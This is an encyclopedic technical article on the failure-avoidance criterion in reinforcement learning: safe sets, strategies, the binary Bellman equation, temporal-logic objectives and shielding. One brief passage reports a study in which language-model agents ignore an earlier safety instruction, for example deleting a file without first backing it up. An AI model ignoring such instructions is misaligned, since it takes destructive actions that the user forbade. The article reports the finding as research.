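# Optimality as avoiding failure forever in reinforcement learning

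## Background: reinforcement learning and its standards of success

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning concerned with learning by trial and error. A program, called an agent, acts in an environment, observes what follows and adjusts its behaviour. Researchers nearly always define the best agent as the one that collects the most reward, where rewards are numbers issued by the environment. *On Avoidance Learning with Partial Observability* (Ameloot, 2016) proposed a different standard, the failure-avoidance criterion. Under this criterion, an agent is optimal if, from some moment on, it never again receives an aversive signal, which is a yes-or-no signal that marks what the agent has just done as a failure.

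### How an agent learns from reward

In reinforcement learning, an agent interacts with its environment in steps. At each step the agent observes the current state of the environment and takes an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a reward, which may be negative. *Reinforcement Learning*, a 1996 survey by Kaelbling, Littman and Moore, gives an example. An agent in state 65 takes action 2, receives a reward of 7 and moves to state 15. There it takes action 1, receives a reward of −4 and returns to state 65. It takes action 2 again, but this time the reward is 5 and the next state is 44. Ameloot calls this non-determinism: the same action in the same state can have different results. Agents have to cope with it in most realistic settings.

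A policy is a rule that determines which actions the agent may take, given what it observes. In the textbook case, it assigns each state either one action or a probability for each action. Learning means improving the policy. After each action, the agent observes the reward and the next state, but nobody tells it which action would have been best. So it has to explore, which means sometimes taking actions that turn out badly. It also has to work out which past actions contributed to a reward that arrives much later, since an action that earns nothing immediately may make a large reward possible twenty steps on.

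Many algorithms handle delayed reward by keeping running estimates. In Q-learning, one of the best known, the agent stores a number $Q(s,a)$ for every state $s$ and action $a$, as an estimate of the reward to come if it takes $a$ in $s$ and acts well afterwards. When it has taken $a$ in $s$, received reward $r$ and arrived in state $s'$, it corrects the estimate:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left(r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\right)$$

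The step size $\alpha$ sets how far the estimate moves towards the latest evidence, and the discount factor $\gamma$ shrinks later rewards. Suppose all estimates start at zero, with $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\gamma = 0.9$. If an action in state B earns a reward of 10, its estimate rises to 5. The next time the agent steps from state A to state B, with no reward, the estimate for that step rises to 0.5 × 0.9 × 5 = 2.25. In this way value spreads backwards from the rewards to the actions that lead to them. Kaelbling and colleagues state the conditions under which such estimates settle on the correct values. Among other things, the agent must keep trying every action in every state forever, and the step size must slowly shrink.

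### Markov decision processes

The standard mathematical model of all this is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It has four parts:

- a set of states $S$;
- a set of actions $A$;
- a reward function $R(s,a)$, the expected immediate reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$;
- a transition function $T(s,a,s')$, the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$.

The word "Markov" refers to the assumption that the chances of reaching each next state, given by $T$, depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. In the example above, action 2 in state 65 led to different states on two occasions, but the odds were the same both times.

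If $R$ and $T$ are known, and the states and actions are few enough to list, a computer can work out the best policy without trial and error. Reinforcement learning is for cases where $R$ and $T$ are unknown. The plain MDP also assumes that the agent sees the state exactly. In a partially observable MDP, the agent gets only an observation, which may leave out or blur much of the state. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024), a book-length overview, describes solving such problems exactly as "wildly intractable", so in practice people approximate the solution.

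Control theory, the engineering discipline that designs controllers for machines and processes, studies much the same problem using different terms. It calls the agent the controller, and it usually counts costs where reinforcement learning counts rewards. This second difference is mostly one of sign. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) points out that maximising reward is the same as minimising cost if reward is set equal to negative cost.

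### Three ways to add up reward

"Collect the most reward" is not yet a definition, because rewards arrive over time and someone has to decide how to weigh them. An optimality criterion settles this. Dewanto and Gallagher (2021), in *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning*, put it in general form: choose a function $v$ that assigns a value to each policy $\pi$ from each starting state $s$, and call a policy $\pi^*$ optimal if

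$$v(\pi^*, s) \ge v(\pi, s) \quad \text{for every policy } \pi \text{ and every state } s.$$

The expected total reward, the obvious choice for $v$, can't always rank policies when the agent runs forever, because a policy that earns 1 per step and one that earns 2 per step both add up to infinity. Three other choices are in common use. Below, $r_t$ is the reward $t$ steps from now and $E$ is the expected value, the average over the possible random outcomes.

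**Finite horizon.** The agent maximises its reward over the next $h$ steps and disregards the rest:

$$E\left[\sum_{t=0}^{h-1} r_t\right]$$

A finite-horizon objective suits a task with a known deadline. The best action in a given state can change as the deadline approaches, because an action that yields reward only after ten steps is useless when five remain.

**Discounted reward.** The agent counts all future rewards, but multiplies a reward $t$ steps away by $\gamma^t$, where $\gamma$ is at least 0 and less than 1:

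$$E\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t\right]$$

The discounted sum is finite as long as the rewards are bounded. The discount factor $\gamma$ can be read as an interest rate, as the probability of surviving another step, or as a device for keeping the sum finite. If it is a survival probability, the agent expects to last about $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps. In Murphy's example, a system that acts every tenth of a second with $\gamma = 0.95$ expects to last about two seconds. Dewanto and Gallagher note that, under this reading, a constant $\gamma$ implies that the chance of the run ending is the same whatever the agent does and wherever it is. This is plainly false for a robot that can drive off a ledge.

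**Average reward.** The agent maximises its reward per step over the long run:

$$\lim_{h\to\infty} \frac{1}{h}\, E\left[\sum_{t=0}^{h-1} r_t\right]$$

The average-reward criterion gives every moment the same weight, so rewards from any finite opening period don't affect the result. *Sharp Convergence and Sample Complexity of Policy Mirror Descent for Average-Reward MDPs* (2026) notes that starting conditions matter under discounting, while the average depends on the behaviour the system eventually settles into. Two policies with the same long-run average therefore tie, even if one earned a great deal at the start and the other earned nothing. A refinement called bias optimality breaks such ties in favour of the policy with the better start.

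Discounting is the most popular of the three, partly because its mathematics is easier. The monograph *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still concentrates on discounted and finite-horizon problems and treats average reward as a classic alternative that is natural for tasks that never end.

The choice of standard matters even for very simple problems. In an example from Kaelbling and colleagues, the agent makes a single decision, choosing between three paths at the start. The first path takes two unrewarded steps to reach a loop that gives a reward of +2 on every step forever. The second takes five unrewarded steps to reach a loop that gives +10, and the third takes six to reach a loop that gives +11.

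| Path | Finite horizon, h = 5 | Discounted, γ = 0.9 | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| to the +2 loop | **6** | 16.2 | 2 |
| to the +10 loop | 0 | **59.0** | 10 |
| to the +11 loop | 0 | 58.5 | **11** |

The best path differs between criteria and also depends on their parameters. With a horizon of 6 instead of 5, the +10 loop beats the +2 loop by 10 to 8, and from a horizon of 17 onwards the +11 loop is best. Under discounting, the +2 loop is best for any $\gamma$ below about 0.585 and the +11 loop for any $\gamma$ above 10/11, so raising $\gamma$ from 0.90 to 0.92 changes the best choice from the +10 loop to the +11 loop. Dewanto and Gallagher report that in any MDP with finitely many states and actions, the possible discount factors fall into a finite number of intervals, each with its own optimal policy. A policy that stays optimal for every $\gamma$ from some point up to 1 is called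 Blackwell optimal, after the mathematician who studied such policies in 1962.

### A standard without reward

These criteria all rank policies by a number, but Ameloot's does not. His framework has no explicit reward, and an agent is optimal "if it can (learn to) avoid aversive signals forever". The words "learn to" allow the agent any number of failures during learning, provided that they stop. The criterion therefore resembles average reward, which is also unaffected by a bad start.

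But an agent can only pass or fail by this standard. If none of the three paths in the example ever produces an aversive signal, an agent that settles into the +2 loop is as optimal as one that settles into the +11 loop. If the +11 loop contains an aversive signal, an agent on that loop will keep meeting the signal forever, so it fails, however large its rewards. A single aversive signal on the way to the +10 loop would be harmless by comparison, if the agent travels that way only once. A designer who wants the agent to do more than avoid failure has to build that goal into the aversive signals, for example by treating lateness as a failure.

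Ameloot's motive was partly biological. An animal has to find food or return home before it gets lost or exhausted, using limited senses in a world where the same movement does not always have the same effect. Ameloot includes both limitations in his model. The agent sees only a set of features, which are true-or-false facts about the state, rather than the state itself. The model also specifies only which next states are possible, whereas an MDP gives the probability of each. Ameloot had a technical motive too. He doubted that an agent relying on estimates of reward would reliably learn to avoid trouble, and he wanted an algorithm that would permanently rule out an action that led to it.

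Some of this goes back to Ameloot and Van den Bussche's (2015) study of learning to navigate, *On the convergence of cycle detection for navigational reinforcement learning*. They treated reward as either present or absent, accepted routes that were not the shortest, and left negative signals for later work.

The literature on the criterion is small, and its exact wording comes from one paper, but the underlying idea is much more widespread. Ameloot names a close predecessor, a 1994 algorithm by Heger that records the worst cost each action has ever produced and uses it to choose actions. Researchers in control theory, formal verification and safe reinforcement learning also developed closely related ideas independently of him.

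The central concept in control theory is the viability kernel, or safe set, which *Safe Value Functions* (2021) defines as the set of states from which a system can avoid failure for all time. The concept is needed because a system that only avoids failure one step at a time can reach a state where failure is unavoidable, as when a car gets too close to a wall to brake in time. Reinforcement learning research has since used the kernel too, for instance in *Viability of Future Actions* (2025) and *Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

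Formal verification, the field that mathematically proves that systems meet their specifications, models the problem as a game. *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (2024) uses the term "winning states" for states from which some way of acting keeps every possible outcome safe. A shield is a component that enforces such a way of acting. In one version, described in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), the shield removes unsafe actions before the agent chooses, and the agent then pursues reward using the actions that remain.

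The most closely related work is in safe reinforcement learning, which studies agents that must avoid harm as well as perform well. In *Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty*, Castellano, Min and colleagues (2021) give the agent a damage signal that is either 0 or 1, and have it rule out state-action pairs that lead to damage. They argue that finding safe actions is a separate problem from finding the best ones, and an easier one, because safety is a yes-or-no matter. This is very close to Ameloot's thinking, but they do not cite him, and he cites nothing on viability. *Arrive and Survive* (2026) also uses a one-bit signal, training agents to reach goals and stay alive when all they are told about failure is that the run has ended. Unlike Ameloot's agent, which has only failures to learn from, the agent in *Arrive and Survive* also has a goal to reach, and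 Castellano and colleagues' agent maximises reward among the safe policies.

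## What it means to avoid failure forever

To state the criterion exactly, one has to say what the agent can do, what can happen to it and what counts as failure. Ameloot puts all of this into a single object, the task:

$$T = (S, B, A, F, \delta, \varphi, \Omega)$$

- $S$ is the set of states, which may be infinite.
- $B$ is the finite set of start states, a subset of $S$.
- $A$ is the finite set of actions.
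- $F$ is the finite set of features that the agent can observe.
- $\delta$ is the transition function: $\delta(s,a)$ is the set of states that may follow when the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$.
- $\varphi$ is the feature function: $\varphi(s)$ is the set of features that hold in state $s$.
- $\Omega$ is the set of state-action pairs that can produce an aversive signal.

A task is much like a Markov decision process without rewards or probabilities. Every state must be reachable from some start state. The set $\Omega$ contains the state-action pairs that can produce an aversive signal, though a pair need not produce its signal every time.

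Suppose a car is driving towards a wall. A state is a pair of whole numbers: the free distance to the wall, from 0 to 10 metres, and the speed, from 0 to 4 metres per step. The car may start in any of these 55 states. At each step the agent brakes, holds its speed or accelerates, which changes the speed by −1, 0 or +1 within the limits, and the car then moves forward at its new speed. If the new speed exceeds the free distance, the car hits the wall, the agent receives an aversive signal, and the car comes to rest in state (0, 0). For now, the agent sees both numbers, so every state has its own feature.

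### Strategies

In Ameloot's framework a policy $\pi$ assigns to each feature a set of actions, which may be empty. In state $s$ the agent may take any action that at least one of the features present proposes:

$$act(s,\pi) = \bigcup_{f \in \varphi(s)} \pi(f)$$

If this set is empty, the state is blocked. A policy is a strategy for a start state $s_0$ if it meets two conditions:

1. $act(s_0,\pi) \neq \emptyset$.
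2. For every state $s \in S$ and every action $a \in act(s,\pi)$:
   - (a) $act(s',\pi) \neq \emptyset$ for every $s' \in \delta(s,a)$;
   - (b) $(s,a) \notin \Omega$.

Condition 1 means that the policy permits at least one action at the start. Under 2(a), no permitted action can lead to a blocked state, and under 2(b), none can produce an aversive signal. An agent that follows a strategy therefore has a permitted action at every step, whichever states come about. Without 2(a), a policy could meet the other conditions by permitting no actions once failure was near. All permitted actions have to be safe because the agent chooses freely among them.

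Condition 2 covers every state on which the policy acts, including states that the agent would never reach from $s_0$. Ameloot's smallest example has two start states, 1 and 2, and one action, $a$, which always returns the agent to the state it was in. Taking $a$ can produce an aversive signal in state 1 but not in state 2. State 1 has feature $f$ and state 2 has feature $g$. The policy with $\pi(f) = \emptyset$ and $\pi(g) = \{a\}$ is a strategy for state 2. If $\pi(f)$ were $\{a\}$ instead, the policy would no longer be a strategy for state 2, even though an agent that starts there never reaches state 1.

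Ameloot imposes this strict global condition because a learning agent tries many actions, and some take it to states that the strategy alone would never visit. If the strategy proposed something harmful in one of those states, the agent could follow it and still receive an aversive signal. A-learning, which permanently deletes feature-action pairs that lead to trouble, would then delete part of a strategy that works from the start state.

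A strategy is sufficient for avoiding failure forever but not necessary, because some policies that never fail don't count as strategies. Suppose states 1 and 2 share their only feature, action $a$ is harmless in state 1 but harmful in state 2, and only action $b$ leads from 1 to 2. An agent that starts in state 1 and always takes $a$ never fails, yet its policy also assigns $a$ to state 2 and so violates 2(b). Ameloot acknowledges that on some tasks without a strategy, a run of his algorithm can still end in permanent success.

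### States that are already lost

An agent that avoids only the actions that crash the car immediately will still crash. Suppose the car is in state (5, 4), with five metres free and a speed of 4. Braking takes it to (2, 3), and braking again takes it to (0, 2). If it brakes once more, it still has a speed of 1 and no room left, so it crashes. The first two steps brought no aversive signal, but the crash was already unavoidable in (5, 4). If the agent got there by accelerating from (9, 3), accelerating was its mistake, and it received no aversive signal for that action.

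To find all such states, start with the full set of states and remove the hopeless ones in rounds. In each round, a state stays only if it has at least one action that cannot produce an aversive signal and cannot lead to a state outside the current set:

$$X_0 = S, \qquad X_{i+1} = \{\, s \in X_i : \text{some } a \text{ has } (s,a) \notin \Omega \text{ and } \delta(s,a) \subseteq X_i \,\}$$

With finitely many states the procedure must end, because every round except the last removes something. For the car, the least free distance at which a state survives is as follows:

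| Speed | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 3 | 5 | 6 |

Round 1 removes the six states in which even braking crashes the car at once. Round 2 removes three more, round 3 removes only (5, 4), and round 4 removes nothing. From a state removed in round $k$, the car crashes in $k$ steps if the agent delays the crash as long as possible. The 45 remaining states are the safe set. In this example, they are the states in which a car at speed $v$ has at least its braking distance, $v(v-1)/2$ metres, left.

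If the agent can tell the states apart, the safe set also determines the most permissive strategy. In each safe state, this strategy allows exactly the actions that can neither produce an aversive signal nor lead out of the set. It proposes no actions outside the safe set. In (10, 2) it allows all three actions, but in (5, 3) it allows only braking.

Control theorists call the safe set the viability kernel. *A Quantitative Approach to Reach-Avoid Reachability Analysis for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Control Systems* (2025) equates it with two other standard objects. The first is the largest safe controlled invariant set, meaning the largest set of non-failing states that a controller can keep the system inside. The second is the complement of the backward reachable set, where the backward reachable set contains the states from which failure is inevitable.

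Heim and Spröwitz (2018), in *Beyond Basins of Attraction*, used the same trimming procedure on simple models of a running leg. The state was the body's height at the top of each hop, the action was the angle at which the leg lands, and failure meant hitting the ground or reversing direction. They started with an 800 by 800 grid of state-action pairs and repeatedly deleted pairs that led outside the current set, then states with no pairs left. How far ahead an agent has to look depends on the system. In the leg models, nearly every action that avoided an immediate fall also survived the full procedure, so looking one step ahead would almost have been enough. For the car, looking one step ahead finds only six of the ten lost states.

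Distance and speed are continuous, so a grid can only approximate the viability kernel. *From lakes and glades to viability algorithms* (2017) describes the Saint-Pierre algorithm, a standard grid-based method whose result generally includes some states outside the kernel, though fewer as the grid gets finer. This error is dangerous because it presents lost states as safe. The method in *A Quantitative Approach to Reach-Avoid Reachability Analysis for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Control Systems* errs towards caution instead, by overestimating the set of lost states at any resolution.

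### The binary Bellman equation

An equation can take the place of the rounds. Castellano, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Learning safety critics via a non-contractive binary Bellman operator*, assume a deterministic system, in which action $a$ in state $s$ always leads to the same next state $s'$. Let $i(s)$ be 1 if $s$ is a failure state and 0 otherwise. Let $b(s,a)$ be 1 if the pair is unsafe and 0 if the agent can take $a$ in $s$ and still avoid failure forever. Then

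$$b(s,a) = i(s) + (1 - i(s)) \min_{a'} b(s',a')$$

In words, a pair is unsafe if the current state is a failure, or if every action in the next state is unsafe.

Q-learning is based on a similar equation for reward, where the discount factor guarantees exactly one solution. The binary equation has no discount factor and can have many solutions. For example, a parked car that holds its speed at zero returns to the same state, so the equation for that action reduces to the condition that the action is unsafe if every action available in that state is unsafe. This condition is consistent whether the action is labeled safe or unsafe.

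Castellano and colleagues proved that all solutions but one are usable. Each usable solution identifies a region where the agent can stay forever without failing and which it cannot enter from outside. This region may leave out some safe states. For example, if the agent can park safely in two places with no road between them, a solution may label one safe and the other unsafe. However, a usable solution never labels a state safe if failure from that state is unavoidable.

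The exception is the spurious solution, $b = 1$ everywhere, which labels every action in every state unsafe. It satisfies the equation because each label agrees with the labels one step later, even where no chain of steps ends in an actual failure. A policy built on it would leave every state blocked, in Ameloot's terms. Removing states in rounds avoids this solution because the procedure starts by treating everything as safe and removes a state only when the removal can be traced to an actual failure.

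A neural network trained to satisfy the equation has no such protection. Castellano and colleagues therefore gave theirs a set of state-action pairs known in advance to be safe, which in their experience helped keep it from settling on the spurious solution. They tested the method on a pendulum that had to stay above the horizontal, and the learned policy was safe in almost every run. A rival method used a discount factor of 0.9999 to make the solution unique, but it became fully safe only with a cautious threshold, which left the agent fewer actions to choose from.

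### "Never" and "eventually never again"

A car that starts in (5, 4) cannot avoid crashing. After the crash it stands at the wall in (0, 0), where it can stay forever without another signal, so it can easily avoid failing again.

Linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about endless sequences of events, distinguishes these two goals. In this notation, $\mathsf{G}$ means "always" and $\mathsf{F}$ means "eventually", so "never fail" is $\mathsf{G}\,\neg\text{bad}$ and "eventually never fail again" is $\mathsf{F}\,\mathsf{G}\,\neg\text{bad}$. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, illustrate the difference with two classic exercises. In one, a pole on a cart must always stay up, which is $\mathsf{G}\,\text{up}$. In the other, the agent must swing a pendulum up and then keep it there, which is $\mathsf{F}\,\mathsf{G}\,\text{up}$.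 Researchers in formal verification call the first kind of goal a safety objective and the second a co-Büchi objective. *A PSPACE Algorithm for Almost-Sure Rabin Objectives in Multi-Environment MDPs* (2024) defines a run as meeting a co-Büchi objective if every state it visits infinitely often is permitted.

Ameloot's criterion involves both. $\mathsf{F}\,\mathsf{G}\,\neg\text{bad}$ describes the agent's whole life, learning included, while $\mathsf{G}\,\neg\text{bad}$ describes the policy it ends with. The difference matters for evidence. A single crash refutes "never fail", but no finite record, however bad, refutes "eventually never fail again", because the latest crash may have been the last. Nor can a finite record confirm either of them. (Whether an agent can learn such objectives from finite data is a separate question.)

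The two goals differ only if something happens after a failure. In *Safe Value Functions*, a system that fails stays in a failed state forever. *Viability of Future Actions* also covers systems that fail and then return to the safe set, like the car at the wall. Even a system that can continue after failing must be able to reach the safe set to stop failing. *Qualitative Analysis of Partially-observable Markov Decision Processes* (2009) proves that if an agent cannot reach a state from which it can stay safe with probability one, it will fail infinitely often with probability one, whatever it does. Where a system restarts can therefore determine whether it ever stops failing. If someone puts the car back in (5, 4) after every crash, it will keep crashing forever.

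### Impossible, probability zero, or merely unlikely

The definition of a strategy requires that no possible outcome be a failure. A weaker standard would require only that failure have probability zero, and a still weaker one that its probability be small. Both are common elsewhere, but neither can be applied to Ameloot's tasks as they stand because the tasks contain no probabilities.

Doyen, Massart and Shirmohammadi (2013) give the usual terms in *Limit Synchronization in Markov Decision Processes*. An agent wins surely if every possible run meets the objective, and almost surely if it meets the objective with probability one. It wins limit-surely if, for any margin of error above zero, it has a policy whose chance of missing the objective is within that margin. An agent can win almost surely without winning surely. For example, someone who tosses a coin until it shows heads will succeed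 with probability one, although an endless run of tails remains possible.

In a Markov decision process with finitely many states and actions, all three coincide for the objective of never failing. Any possible failure happens after finitely many steps, each with positive probability, so the failure has positive probability too. Better policies can't make that probability arbitrarily small either. In a state that drops out in round $r$, every action either fails or has some chance of leading to a state that dropped out earlier. If $p$ is the smallest positive transition probability, the chance of failure within $r$ steps is therefore at least $p^r$ under any policy. *Limit-sure Winning in Team Games without Shared Randomness* (2026) proves that the equivalence also holds for a team playing against an opponent.

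Avoiding failure forever is a stricter standard than keeping the risk of failure below a fixed small level. Suppose the road is icy and each attempt to brake fails with probability 1/10, leaving the speed unchanged. In state (3, 1), the car hits the wall only if the brakes fail four times in a row, a chance of 1 in 10,000. This state is safe under a rule that tolerates a risk of 1 in 1,000. Under the strict definition, no state in which the car is moving is safe, and the safe set shrinks from 45 states to the 11 in which the car stands still. No real brakes are perfect, so a designer who applies the strict definition literally has to leave some possible outcomes out of $\delta$ or keep the car parked.

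### How small risks accumulate

The case for the strict standard is that "forever" is a very long time. If a system runs a risk $\varepsilon$ at every step, its chance of failing within $n$ steps is

$$1 - (1 - \varepsilon)^n$$

*Viability of Future Actions* calls a policy δ-safe if, in any safe state, it gives each unsafe action a probability of at most δ (here a small number, not the transition function). However small δ is, an agent that takes a fatal action with that probability at every step will eventually fail. With a risk of 1 in 10,000 per step, the chance of failure is about 63% within 10,000 steps and over 99% within 50,000.

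The risk need not be constant for this to happen. Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents*, prove a general version. Suppose that, whatever has happened so far, an agent that has not yet failed runs a risk of at least $\varepsilon_k$ at step $k$. Its chance of surviving $n$ steps is then at most

$$\prod_{k=1}^{n} (1 - \varepsilon_k) \;\le\; \exp\left(-\sum_{k=1}^{n} \varepsilon_k\right)$$

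If the sum of the risks grows without limit, the right-hand side goes to zero and failure is certain, even if the steps aren't independent.

A shrinking risk is therefore not enough to give a positive chance of surviving forever. If the risk at step $k$ is $1/(k+1)$, both the risk and the chance of surviving $n$ steps, which is $1/(n+1)$, tend to zero. If the risk is $1/(k+1)^2$, the risks have a finite sum and the chance of surviving forever is exactly one half. Shen and colleagues give the example of a risk of $2^{-k}$, which leaves a chance of about 29%. They also point out the other way to survive, which is to enter a region where the risk is zero and never leave it.

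They study language-model agents that overlook a safety instruction from much earlier in a conversation, for instance to back up a file before deleting it. In 11.5% of their paired tests, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 obeyed the instruction when the user repeated it and broke it when the user did not. Failure is certain in the long run only if the risk at each step stays high enough for the sum of the risks to diverge, which this rate alone does not show.

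In a fixed environment, nothing ensures that the risk of failure keeps shrinking over time, so surviving forever usually requires a permanently safe region. Wu, Ong and Xue (2026) prove this for a class of systems with continuous states and random disturbances in *PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions*. Some state has a positive chance, however small, of staying within given bounds forever if and only if those bounds contain a set that no possible disturbance can push the system out of. The theorem assumes, among other things, that the disturbances are independent and limited in size.

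### No ranking among failures

The failure-avoidance criterion does not distinguish between policies when all of them fail. In state (5, 4), an agent that brakes hits the wall on the third step at a speed of 1, and an agent that holds its speed hits it on the second step at a speed of 4. The difference would matter to a passenger, but the criterion counts both crashes simply as failures.

Replacing the yes-or-no verdict with a probability only partly helps. Yang and colleagues define the value of a policy as its probability of satisfying the formula, so a policy with a 90% chance of never failing ranks above one with a 50% chance. But a policy with a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing at each step and a policy with a 1 in 2 chance both have zero probability of surviving forever. They therefore tie, although the first lasts 10,000 steps on average and the second lasts two.

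## How aversive signals say what is allowed and what is forbidden

Under the failure-avoidance criterion, a designer specifies the agent's behaviour by choosing $\Omega$, the set of state-action pairs that can produce an aversive signal. Ameloot compares these signals to borders around undesirable parts of the state space. The designer needs to draw only those borders. The environment's dynamics then determine which other actions are also forbidden because they can lead out of the safe set.

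*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of an agent crossing a grid where it can slip into lava. The designer supplies a single label, "the agent is in lava". A program then computes the risk of every state-action pair and removes the unsafe actions at every step, tolerating a small risk of 1 in 100 or 1 in 1,000, depending on the setting. This keeps the agent a minimum distance from the lava, although nobody wrote a rule about distance. The calculation doesn't use a goal either. *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) notes that rewards are irrelevant to computing a safe set.

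### Combining rules

Ameloot's own illustration is a robot that has to move boxes in a storehouse as fast as possible. The designer arranges for an aversive signal whenever the robot exceeds a reasonable time limit. If battery use matters too, the designer adds a signal for that. The forbidden pairs combine by simple union:

$$\Omega = \Omega_{\text{time}} \cup \Omega_{\text{battery}}$$

The robot fails if it breaks either rule, so nobody has to decide how many seconds a unit of charge is worth.

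Safe sets don't combine as simply. Suppose the robot is 6 metres from a shelf and has 4 steps in which to get there. In each step it can drive slowly, which covers 1 metre and uses 1 unit of charge, or fast, which covers 2 metres and uses 3 units. It has an allowance of charge for the journey, and exceeding the allowance produces a signal. These are the ways to cover exactly 6 metres:

| Journey | Steps | Charge used |
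|---|---|---|
| 6 slow | 6 | 6 |
| 1 fast, 4 slow | 5 | 7 |
| 2 fast, 2 slow | 4 | 8 |
| 3 fast | 3 | 9 |

With an allowance of 7 units, the robot could either meet the deadline or stay within the allowance, but not both. With 8 units it can do both, but only by mixing two fast steps with two slow ones. In general, a state that is safe under the combined rules is also safe under each rule separately, but the reverse need not hold, so checking the rules one at a time is not enough.

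### Navigation with a deadline

Ameloot works out one family of tasks in full. An agent moves around a rectangular grid towards a target. When it reaches the target, it receives a new one, and this can go on forever. It has nine actions:

- *left*, *right*, *up* and *down*, which always work;
- four diagonal moves, which are unreliable: *left-up* may take the agent left and up, only left, or only up;
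- *wait*, which leaves the agent where it is.

A move that would take the agent off the grid also leaves it where it is.

The state consists of the agent's location, the target's location and a clock. The clock starts at $\tau$, falls by one with every step that doesn't reach the target, and returns to $\tau$ when the agent reaches it. $\Omega$ contains every action in every state where the clock is at 0, so the agent has to reach each target within $\tau$ steps. The agent observes a single feature, which combines the clock with the target's offset from the agent's location. An offset of $(3,2)$ means the target is three squares to the right and two squares down.

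Ameloot proves that a strategy exists for every start state, provided that every target is less than $\tau$ straight moves away from every start location and from every other target. Let $d$ be the number of straight moves to the target and $t$ the time on the clock. The policy in the proof acts only where

$$d < t$$

and proposes nothing elsewhere. Where it acts, it moves horizontally until the agent is level with the target, and then vertically. Four observations show that this is a strategy:

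- At the start, $d < \tau = t$ by assumption.
- A straight move towards the target lowers both $d$ and $t$ by one, so $d$ stays below $t$.
- On arrival, the clock returns to $\tau$, and the next target is less than $\tau$ moves away.
- Since $d$ is never negative, $d < t$ means that $t$ is above 0, so no action can produce a signal.

With the target at offset $(3,2)$ and $\tau = 9$, the journey goes as follows:

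| Action | Offset afterwards | $d$ | $t$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | (3, 2) | 5 | 9 |
| right | (2, 2) | 4 | 8 |
| right | (1, 2) | 3 | 7 |
| right | (0, 2) | 2 | 6 |
| down | (0, 1) | 1 | 5 |
| down | target reached | new target | 9 |

The agent can wait up to four times and still reach the target in time. Each wait lowers $t$ by one and leaves $d$ unchanged, so after four waits both are 5. The agent then makes its five moves with the clock at 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1. If it waited a fifth time, it would have to make the last of its five straight moves with the clock at 0, which can produce a signal.

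The proof requires $d < t$, which allows only three waits because the inequality fails after the fourth. This is one step stricter than necessary, since the proof would also work with $d \le t$, as long as $t$ is at least 1. The assumption about distances is also too strict by one step, because with $\tau = 9$ the agent can reach a target nine moves away in time.

After a fifth wait, the diagonal move *right-down* could still save the agent if it brings the agent two moves closer in a single step. But in the worst case it brings the agent only one move closer, and a strategy has to work for every possible outcome.

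Ameloot points out that his policy is not the most permissive. If the time limit is generous, the agent can wander until the deadline gets close. The difference $t - d$ measures how much it can wander. A step towards the target leaves this difference unchanged, a wait reduces it by one, and a step away reduces it by two. The agent may take any action whose worst outcome leaves $t - d$ at zero or above. A diagonal move towards a target at $(3,2)$ leaves $t - d$ unchanged, but if the target is at $(3,0)$, *right-down* may move the agent down but not right, which reduces $t - d$ by two.

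This task gives no reward for reaching a target, but every target has a deadline, so an agent that never fails must keep reaching targets forever.

### Which rules signals can express

Deadlines are essential here, for a reason that computer scientists worked out when they were studying the correctness of programs. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, treat a property as a set of infinite sequences of states, namely the sequences that satisfy it. They call a property $P$ a safety property if every sequence that violates it does so at some identifiable point, after which nothing can put things right. In symbols, with $\sigma_i$ for the first $i$ states of a sequence $\sigma$:

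$$\sigma \notin P \;\Rightarrow\; \text{there is an } i \text{ such that } \sigma_i\beta \notin P \text{ for every continuation } \beta$$

A designer can turn any safety property into an aversive signal by having the signal occur at the step where the property is violated, provided that the state contains enough information to identify that step. Conversely, a rule that forbids a signal from ever occurring is always a safety property, because any occurrence of the signal comes after finitely many steps.

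"Never hit the wall" is a safety property. So is "reach the goal within $n$ steps", because an agent that has not arrived after $n$ steps has permanently broken the rule. "Reach the goal eventually" is not a safety property, because an agent that has not arrived after a million steps may still arrive later, so an aversive signal would not be justified at any step.

Alpern and Schneider call a property a liveness property if every finite history can be extended to satisfy it. "Reach the goal some day" is a liveness property. Ameloot's criterion is also one, because no finite record can refute it, even though each rule the agent learns to obey must be a safety property. Alpern and Schneider also prove that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. For a rule such as "stay on the road until you reach the depot, and do reach it", signals can enforce staying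 on the road, but they can enforce arrival only if the designer adds a deadline.

Adding a deadline changes the task, because someone has to choose a number of steps $n$, which "as fast as possible" doesn't specify. If the limit is too tight, no strategy can meet it, and if it is too loose, the agent may take longer than necessary. Suppose that every move on Ameloot's grid, including the straight ones, has a 1 in 10 chance of leaving the agent where it is. An agent that keeps heading for the target will still reach it eventually with probability one. But any number of moves in a row could fail, so no strategy can guarantee reaching the target within $n$ steps, whatever $n$ is.

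Long-run averages cause a similar difficulty. The rule "be late on at most 1% of journeys in the long run" is not a safety property, because enough punctual journeys can make up for any finite number of late ones. The stricter rule "be late at most once in any hundred consecutive journeys" is one.

Some rules concern what the agent could do, rather than what it does. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) gives the example of an agent that must always be able to return to its start state. A designer who knows how the environment works can easily express this rule by finding the states from which the agent cannot return and putting the actions that can lead to them in $\Omega$. Without that knowledge, the rule is much harder to express, because the agent may lose the ability to return without any change that a sensor could detect.

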